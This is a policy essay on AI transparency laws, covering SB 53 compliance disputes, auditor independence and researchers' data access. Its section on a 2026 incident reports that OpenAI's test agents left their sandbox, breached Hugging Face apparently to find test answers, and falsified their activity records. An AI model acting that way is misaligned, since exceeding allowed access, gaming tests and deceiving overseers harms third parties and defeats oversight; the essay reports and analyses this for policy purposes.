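The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own published framework, first in February 2026 over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law. According to Fortune (2026), it said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

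The Midas Project's later allegation, that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Under the framework, the company will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents for the next three releases, the last of them GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers.

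OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Under that policy, it gave Astra the highest possible rating for hacking risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have done most of the work and reported it under different headings, but readers still cannot find the rating it promised.

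Disclosure partly worked in this dispute, because outsiders could compare a published promise with published results. But they could do so only because the ratings were missing from public documents. If OpenAI had published a tier without running the tests behind it, the Midas Project would have had no way to tell. ARI, an advocacy group, predicted this weakness in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

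At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The attorney general's November lawsuit against OpenAI, the most visible enforcement so far, concerns the tests that led to the Hugging Face hack, not the missing risk ratings.

### An incident that nobody had to report

The hack occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had not told them to attack another company.

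Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar incidents. Companies may be more open once a rival has received the bad publicity, but they still choose what to reveal. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on a German website that OpenAI had not disclosed.

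OpenAI also set limits on the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined 18 days of activity in June and July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular behaviour in May. The two groups agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore learned a good deal about what the agents did, but much less about how the company could have stopped them.

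On 10 August, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the duty to report probably did not apply. Nobody was hurt and known losses were far below a billion dollars, so the incident did not fit the three categories that require actual harm.

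That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer. Each of its conditions raises a separate question:

- **Deception.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's later report found that they had falsified parts of their activity records, which makes this condition easier to meet.
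- **Testing.** The behaviour must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that this excluded OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more convincing. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, and nothing suggests that it meant to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.
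- **Catastrophic risk.** The deception must take place in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because a limited intrusion is a long way from the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition.

The last condition probably excluded the incident. It requires a developer to judge how dangerous an event was before telling the officials who might investigate it. A company could honestly conclude that the risk had not increased "materially" and say nothing, and the state would have no facts to dispute that conclusion.

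The gap came partly from amendments that, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The Office of Emergency Services defends a limited reporting duty, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for an ordinary data breach, but harder to defend when a company's own model has attacked a third party without instructions, because SB 53's supporters hoped to collect that kind of evidence before writing stricter rules.

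The state might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. Arnold and Llerena write that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would also need to know how hard it was for the agents to leave the test environment, how long the company took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to demand these details, with more time to answer when an incident is not urgent.

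### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the act. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure them better throughout development.

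The company defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged research inside OpenAI, or one that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing secrets. A duty to monitor also gives the public little protection unless the developer must report what it finds.

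OpenAI may have changed its mind because the incident revealed a danger it had underestimated. It had commercial reasons too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive, Darren Kimura, who points out that smaller competitors may find the new safeguards harder to afford. The request could also reassure regulators and investors. These motives don't make the proposal bad, since a rule that OpenAI finds convenient may still prevent accidents.

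OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security controls, and said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some evidence that a public incident can influence a developer more than a duty to publish a framework. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop its models from escaping, so it might have made many of the same changes even if nobody outside the company had found out.

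AB 1, the bill to revise SB 53, would go further than OpenAI asked. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would make incidents like the Hugging Face hack reportable and would also lower the law's threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one.

A broader duty to report could give companies another reason to test less. To prevent this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem first. Aviation has long used confidential reports to learn from near misses, but the most serious AI incidents would still need a public account for anyone outside government to act on them.

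## Whether auditors paid by the firms they check report truthfully

Outside audits are meant to check what developers disclose. The signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor hired by the developer it checks has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The same conflict exists in financial accounting, food safety and carbon offsets. The best evidence on how much it matters and what can reduce it comes from factories in western India.

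### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996, the more polluting plants there had needed an annual environmental audit. A private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

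This system already had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could keep the same client for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

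The researchers studied 473 plants and left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed fee of about 900 dollars that covered the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
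4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 1,050 dollars an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 700.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants still under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit. The colleges found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors wrote down a safe number without measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

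Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

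The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Those plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was just over the limit. More truthful AI audits might likewise change little if the worst penalty for a bad report is a $1 million fine.

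### Four changes in one package

The plants under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect. Reported pollution had been falling at these plants during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

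Duflo and colleagues also give reasons to think the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Under the old system, licensing and a limit on repeat business were not enough by themselves to make auditors report truthfully.

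Sending more government inspectors was less effective. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in a report for the research funder 3ie, describe a second part of the project in which retired officials roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two a year to four. The officials found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. A later summary of the research grant on Grantome reports a modest improvement in compliance at a high cost, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

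Gujarat's regulator has since adopted much of the package. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* dates the reform to 2015. Auditors must be randomly assigned and their work double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The regulator also followed the advice to set fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

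India's national rules are less complete than the Gujarat reform. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires random assignment of auditors but leaves their fees to later guidelines. Another clause still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. A government could easily copy random assignment, the most visible part of the Gujarat reform, and leave out the parts that made the reform work.

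### Credit ratings, the 737 MAX and company accounts

Three American cases help to show which features of an audit system matter most.

| | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who checked the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer of the security | The issuer | Almost nobody until a 2006 law gave the Securities and Exchange Commission limited powers |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, from its own staff | Boeing, as their employer | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
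| Company accounts since 2002 | The company, through its board's audit committee | The company | A public inspector of auditors |

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could show them to several rating agencies and choose the one with the most favourable view. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

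Honest agencies would also have made mistakes, because few people expected house prices to fall so far. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues are better evidence of bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The big agencies had valuable reputations to protect, but that was evidently not enough to keep their ratings reliable.

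The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing's appointees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this kind of failure in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the appointed employees knew about the test, but none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the appointees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

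Commercial flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a more independent checker might have been deceived too. But employees who depend on a company for their careers are poorly placed to report its problems to the government. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people whom manufacturers appoint. Freedman and Hadfield, supporting the FRONTIER Act in Fortune (2026), point out that Boeing would not be the only one to decide whether a plane with a structural problem could fly. For the 737 MAX, Boeing and its checkers were less separate than that suggests.

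After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Before that, audit firms reviewed one another's work (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment*, 2015). Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so this case is evidence on what happens when a government mainly changes who inspects auditors.

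Studies suggest that inspecting auditors improves their work. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments blocked the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting auditors in their countries, so he could compare auditors open to inspection with those that weren't. Those open to inspection did better work and were, for instance, more likely to warn that a client might not survive. Shroff (2015), in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, also found that inspections improved the quality of foreign companies' accounts. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors responded more strongly to earnings news after public oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

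These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, and investors' trust doesn't prove accounts are accurate. The inspector also needs protection from the firms it inspects. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty over this and over cheating on training exams.

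### Certifiers that AI developers choose and pay

In his AI Frontiers essay, Weil uses the rating agencies as a warning, arguing that developers would look for the most lenient verifier and that competition between verifiers would therefore lower standards. Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose among licensed auditors, was much like the one the FRONTIER Act would create.

Supporters answer that the government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, and that no verifier could survive without a reputation for honesty. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also stresses that three separate entities would build the system, test it and set the standard. Gujarat had that separation too, but its regulator gave audit reports little more than a formal review. Officials would probably watch a handful of AI developers more closely than Gujarat's regulator could watch the roughly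 20,000 plants it oversees.

The threat of losing its licence deters a verifier from issuing a false certificate only if the falsehood is likely enough to be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the licence would end a business worth 200 million dollars, and that refusing to certify a dangerous model would lose the verifier a client worth 20 million. If a false certificate has an even chance of being discovered, issuing one costs the verifier an expected 100 million, so it refuses. If only a catastrophe with a 1 percent chance of happening would reveal the model's faults, the expected cost is 2 million, so the verifier has a financial reason to approve the model. If officials repeated a fifth of all audits and always found the fault, the expected cost would be at least 40 million, and the verifier would refuse again.

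Reputation is also an imperfect check on auditors. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but in most of the market auditors still gained by reporting falsely. For reputation to work, officials would also need enough expertise to recognise a lenient verifier.

The supporters' favourite counterexample is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Buyers today also want honest tests because a faulty product could hurt them, whereas a frontier model may instead hurt people who didn't buy it.

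Weil would make insurers the verifiers, but he concedes this would not work for the most extreme risks, because an insurer that could never pay for a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks, he would keep some public oversight, require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

Some organisations avoid developers' money. Transluce takes none from OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the backers of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, include foundations, individual donors and an insurance company. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, thinks business customers or insurers could push developers to accept audits. But AVERI has also received donations from employees of frontier developers. Even an evaluator that takes no money may need a developer's permission to return, and it may worry more about losing access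 than it would about losing a fee.

### Paying auditors for vigilance

A government could try to correct these incentives by paying auditors a bounty for each violation they find. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could fail. In the main version, 50 auditors check 50 AI companies. A careful auditor catches 60 percent of unsafe companies but loses one unit of money on the extra work, while a lax auditor catches none and breaks even. The government can't tell the two apart, but the companies can. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy their most successful peers.

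Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1.2 units, and companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful. A careful auditor then has no violations to find, so it collects no bounty and loses one unit, while a lax auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore gradually stop being careful, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova et al. propose paying the 1.2 units to every auditor and taking it back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe conduct. A careful auditor whose clients behave safely now gains 0.2 units, while a lax one loses the payment and breaks even. In the model, many auditors become careful when the risk is high enough for society to want more caution, though some remain lax.

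The proposal depends on the government finding violations that auditors miss, so the government would still have to monitor developers itself. Break-ins are easier to detect than hidden flaws that have not yet caused harm. In the model, payments also have less effect with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and even fewer companies are at the frontier. Careful auditing can also slow useful work when the risk is low, although this matters less if accidents would badly harm outsiders.

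The payments could also worsen the shortage of auditors. Bova et al. note that few organisations may want to become auditors if one missed violation could ruin them. Gujarat's bonus scheme was less harsh, since even the least accurate auditors got a fee. It also rewarded auditors for readings that matched an independent check, so they had nothing to gain from exaggerating pollution.

### Independence when few people can do the work

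Many of the ways to make AI auditors more independent would use up the time of people who are already scarce.

| Design | How it helps | Cost when qualified auditors are few |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Developers can't look for a lenient auditor | There may be only one or two suitable candidates |
| Pooled fees | Developers can't withhold payment | Money and administration, but almost no auditors' time |
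| Back-checks | Auditors risk exposure | Experts must do some of the work twice |
| Rotation | Auditors can't keep a friendly client for long | New auditors must learn each developer's systems |
| Public inspectors | Someone outside the market reviews auditors' work | The government competes for the same experts |

Suppose five developers each need ten evaluators for a year, and only 60 qualified people exist. The audits would take 50 of them and repeating a fifth of the work would take the other ten, leaving nobody to staff a public inspectorate. If evaluators also changed clients every year and needed three months to learn a new developer's systems, the 50 would lose 12.5 person-years of work each year.

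Pooled fees are therefore a sensible first step. A regulator could charge every large developer a levy and pay auditors from it, much as the PCAOB finances itself through fees on public companies and brokers. Auditors would need to be paid enough to do thorough work. But pooled fees do little to reduce an auditor's fear of losing access, so someone other than the developer should also choose the auditor.

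California's AB 1 would let the state assign embedded evaluators. With so few candidates, the state could not rely on chance alone, because a specialist in hacking might know little about biological weapons. It could draw at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, or choose someone itself and publish its reasons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and the same applies to AI. As a compromise on rotation, American accounting rules require the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years but let companies keep the same audit firm. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change firms, but Congress did not require it.

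Back-checks are harder for AI than for pollution, because competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about a developer's safety case, while two chemists who sample the same pipe should get similar readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the checker sometimes secretly changes something to see whether the checker reports it. A regulator could give auditors a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Testing several auditors with the same planted flaw would save experts' time, but it would show only whether the auditors could find that kind of problem.

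Partnership on AI recommends regular tests of auditors' competence, public registers, peer review and publication of disciplinary decisions. Most of these would be cheap, but American accounting relied on peer review before 2002, and peer review may be even weaker in a field where a few organisations know one another well and hope to work together. A small public agency would be more independent. Ten inspectors could read the records behind each audit of five developers and repeat the parts that looked wrong, though they could not do the full audits themselves.

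## Whether a legal right of access gets researchers what they need

Academics who take no money from the company they study avoid one of the conflicts of interest that paid auditors face, but they still need the company's data. Researchers have sought data from social media platforms for more than a decade. At first they relied on the platforms' permission, but since 2023 European Union law has given them a right to some of the data. Their experience is therefore the closest guide to what a similar right to AI developers' data might achieve.

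### Access that a company can take away

In 2020, researchers at New York University launched the Ad Observatory. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The researchers could use this data to check Facebook's public archive of political adverts, which contained much less information about targeting.

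Facebook told them to stop that October and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and it cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. The regulator replied publicly that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, but Facebook kept the accounts closed.

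The researchers also lost access to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking how public posts spread. Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed it to everyone in August 2024 and offered a replacement open to approved academics and nonprofits but not to most journalists. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, had already ended free academic access to its API, the interface programs use to request data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and the data researchers can get.

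### Meta's 2020 election experiments

With a company's permission, researchers can also run studies that no outsider could run alone. Before the 2020 American election, Meta agreed to run experiments with 17 outside academics. Only Meta could rearrange the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Guess et al. and Nyhan et al. published the results on feeds in 2023, and in 2024 Allcott et al. published a study of people who left the platforms for six weeks.

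| Change | What happened on the platform | Effect on political polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Meta's ranking algorithm | Users spent less time there and saw more political and untrustworthy content | None detected |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | Users saw less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news | None detected |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources on Facebook | Users saw less uncivil language | None detected |
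| Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the election | Users took less part in politics, mostly online | No significant change |

These experiments are strong but narrow. They measured the effects of changing adults' feeds for up to three months during a heated campaign, so they can't show how years of using the platforms had already affected those people.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. The academics controlled what their papers said, and Meta did not pay them. But Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics depended on those staff to learn what data existed and what they could ask.

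A later dispute showed why this mattered. Around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit false claims about voting. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that these measures had changed the normal feed while the academics were using it as their comparison, and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter. The ranking algorithm therefore looked better at limiting misinformation than it would have in an ordinary month. The experiment still fairly compared the two feeds as they were that autumn, but readers could easily think it tested Facebook's usual algorithm. The finding that attitudes barely changed is less directly affected.

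### Two rights under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two rights of access to these services' data. Researchers can use both only to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, public security, fundamental rights or children.

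| | Permission | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | Whenever the company agrees | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who decides | The company | The company, applying legal criteria | A national regulator |
| Who can apply | Anyone the company accepts | Researchers without commercial interests, even if they have no institution | Researchers at a research organisation |
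| If the answer is no | Nothing to enforce | Complain to the European Commission or try a court | Challenge the regulator's decision under national law |

Researchers seeking internal data must obtain "vetted" status for a particular project. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must also study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, show that the data are necessary and proportionate, and publish the results free of charge.

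Researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator where the platform is based makes the decision. That is usually Ireland's, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that handing them over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. The two sides can also try mediation. A platform can therefore delay a request, but it can't block one simply by claiming a trade secret.

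Researchers can ask for much more than posts, including the results of a platform's tests of new features, its profiles of users and the flags it attaches to doubtful content. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but under the rules on EUR-Lex the catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request.

### What it took to make X comply

The right to public data has the longer record because it came first, and X has resisted it most. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, including 40 million for obstructing researchers. It was the first fine under the Act. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the decision from a copy that American congressional Republicans published. For five months after the duty began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none.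 It later reported that three employees worked on them part-time. In May 2024, the only month for which the copy shows a figure, X accepted 4.7 percent of applications.

X steered some researchers whose requests it rejected towards a service that sold equivalent data for at least 5,000 dollars a month. This badly weakened its argument that the data were too sensitive to share.

The Commission decided that access must be free, that researchers need not live in the EU or belong to an institution, and that X can't use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from automatically collecting public posts without the company's tools. Under that interpretation, Facebook would have found it harder to justify its action against a project like the Ad Observatory in Europe. The EU's General Court could still reject parts of the decision, which X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings appealed on 16 February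 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*.

Other platforms have handled applications differently. About three-quarters of applications to X have failed, while TikTok approved about three-quarters of those it received, according to conference notes on Snurblog, a site run by the media scholar Axel Bruns. But approval is only the first step, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

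Some researchers have sued for access. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted X's data on discussion of Hungary's election in April 2026. It had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. This time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused. On 17 February a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide the data until the end of June, without a quota. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who were on the winning side, stress in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that the court let researchers sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive.

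Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that the ruling doesn't bind other German courts, and that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act. The ruling still shows how a right differs from permission in practice. When Facebook shut out the New York researchers, they could only protest, whereas the Berlin group got an order that took effect before the election it wanted to study.

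X has since agreed to provide free access, process applications faster and remove its contractual ban on scraping for eligible researchers. It has six months to do this and must then undergo an outside audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 16 July. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures.

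### What approved researchers still can't see

A researcher with approved access may still get a misleading sample. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report a test of Meta's and TikTok's official research tools. They set up artificial accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the research tools.

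Instagram's tool left out 49 percent of the posts because it excluded accounts with too few followers. Between 18 and 23 percent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because TikTok had removed them for breaking its rules. Political posts disappeared about twice as often. A researcher studying illegal content or election interference would want these missing posts, some of which had already reached millions of people.

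The tools also left out most of what the platforms knew about each post. TikTok sent 186 pieces of information to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers. The missing information included moderation labels and signs that a platform had reduced a post's reach. These would help outsiders study the company's decisions as well as its users' behaviour.

This is one of the clearest studies that the right to public data has helped make possible, although it also depended on scraping. Bekavac and Palmieri report no change by Meta or TikTok in response. X did change its access rules, but under pressure from the Commission, which had drawn on complaints from more than 20 researchers and experts. That is useful progress for researchers, but the access rules don't cover how X treats its users.

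X's auditors could make the same comparison to test whether its data are complete. Bekavac and Palmieri fear that the auditors will check only whether the procedures exist. Auditors checking compliance with the Act's risk rules have mostly done only that, and X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round.

### A year without internal data

The right to internal data has produced less. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the researchers' application for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted some public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably return, user reports, and internal guidelines on enforcing TikTok's rules. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a refusal almost four months later.

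The application failed five of the seven conditions. The applicants worked full-time at two universities but could not prove it to the regulator because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. They also had not justified their data request or security plans in enough detail. Two members of their team had taken part in an official trial of the procedure, so inexperience with the rules explains little of the failure. The applicants now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal proceeding and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

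By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). An official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In a September lecture, the researcher Katrin Weller said that regulators had still approved no applications (summarised in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). An analysis published 12 days earlier had described the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch as already using such access, but AlgorithmWatch seems only to have requested it.

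Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator for being strict, since the data could reveal some of European society's most serious weaknesses. They applied before much of the official guidance existed, and later applicants should do better. Some of the difficulty will remain, because researchers have to justify a request for data they have never seen, and Weller described the platforms' catalogues as superficial. The academics working with Meta had a similar problem, but they could at least ask its staff. No study has yet used data obtained through this route, so the route can't yet have changed what a platform does.

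### How far these rights reach AI

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules. Researchers will be able to use Article 40 for ChatGPT from January 2027. They can already use it to request data about AI features in other services the Act covers. AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for internal data, asking how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI summaries.

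It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reported 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, but many conversations involve no search, as Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If so, researchers might be able to request internal data about it, such as records of how often the model gives teenagers dangerous medical advice.

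The right to public data may be less useful for studying chatbots than social media, because ChatGPT writes each answer for one person, while many people can see a post on X. Nobody has established whether such answers are "publicly accessible". If they are, the Commission's reasoning on scraping suggests that OpenAI could not use its terms to stop eligible researchers from collecting them automatically. Researchers in Europe would then have some of the protection that the proposed voluntary safe harbour would offer.

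The Act covers services offered to the public, so it probably gives no access to a model that a developer uses only internally. It also leaves out any chatbot below the user threshold, however capable the model behind it. No AI law fills this gap. The EU's AI Act gives powers over models to regulators and the experts they appoint, but neither it nor the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois give independent researchers a right to request data for their own studies. Even California's proposed AB 1 would send in evaluators chosen by the state, so an academic who wanted to study a different question would still need the developer's permission.

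Outside researchers can test a released AI model more easily than they can test a social media feed. Anyone can put the same thousand questions to a model and compare the answers, whereas outsiders can rearrange a Facebook feed only for volunteers who install special software, and on a much smaller scale than Meta can. If a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also study its internals. For studying a model's public behaviour, the freedom to test it without losing an account may therefore matter more than a right to data.

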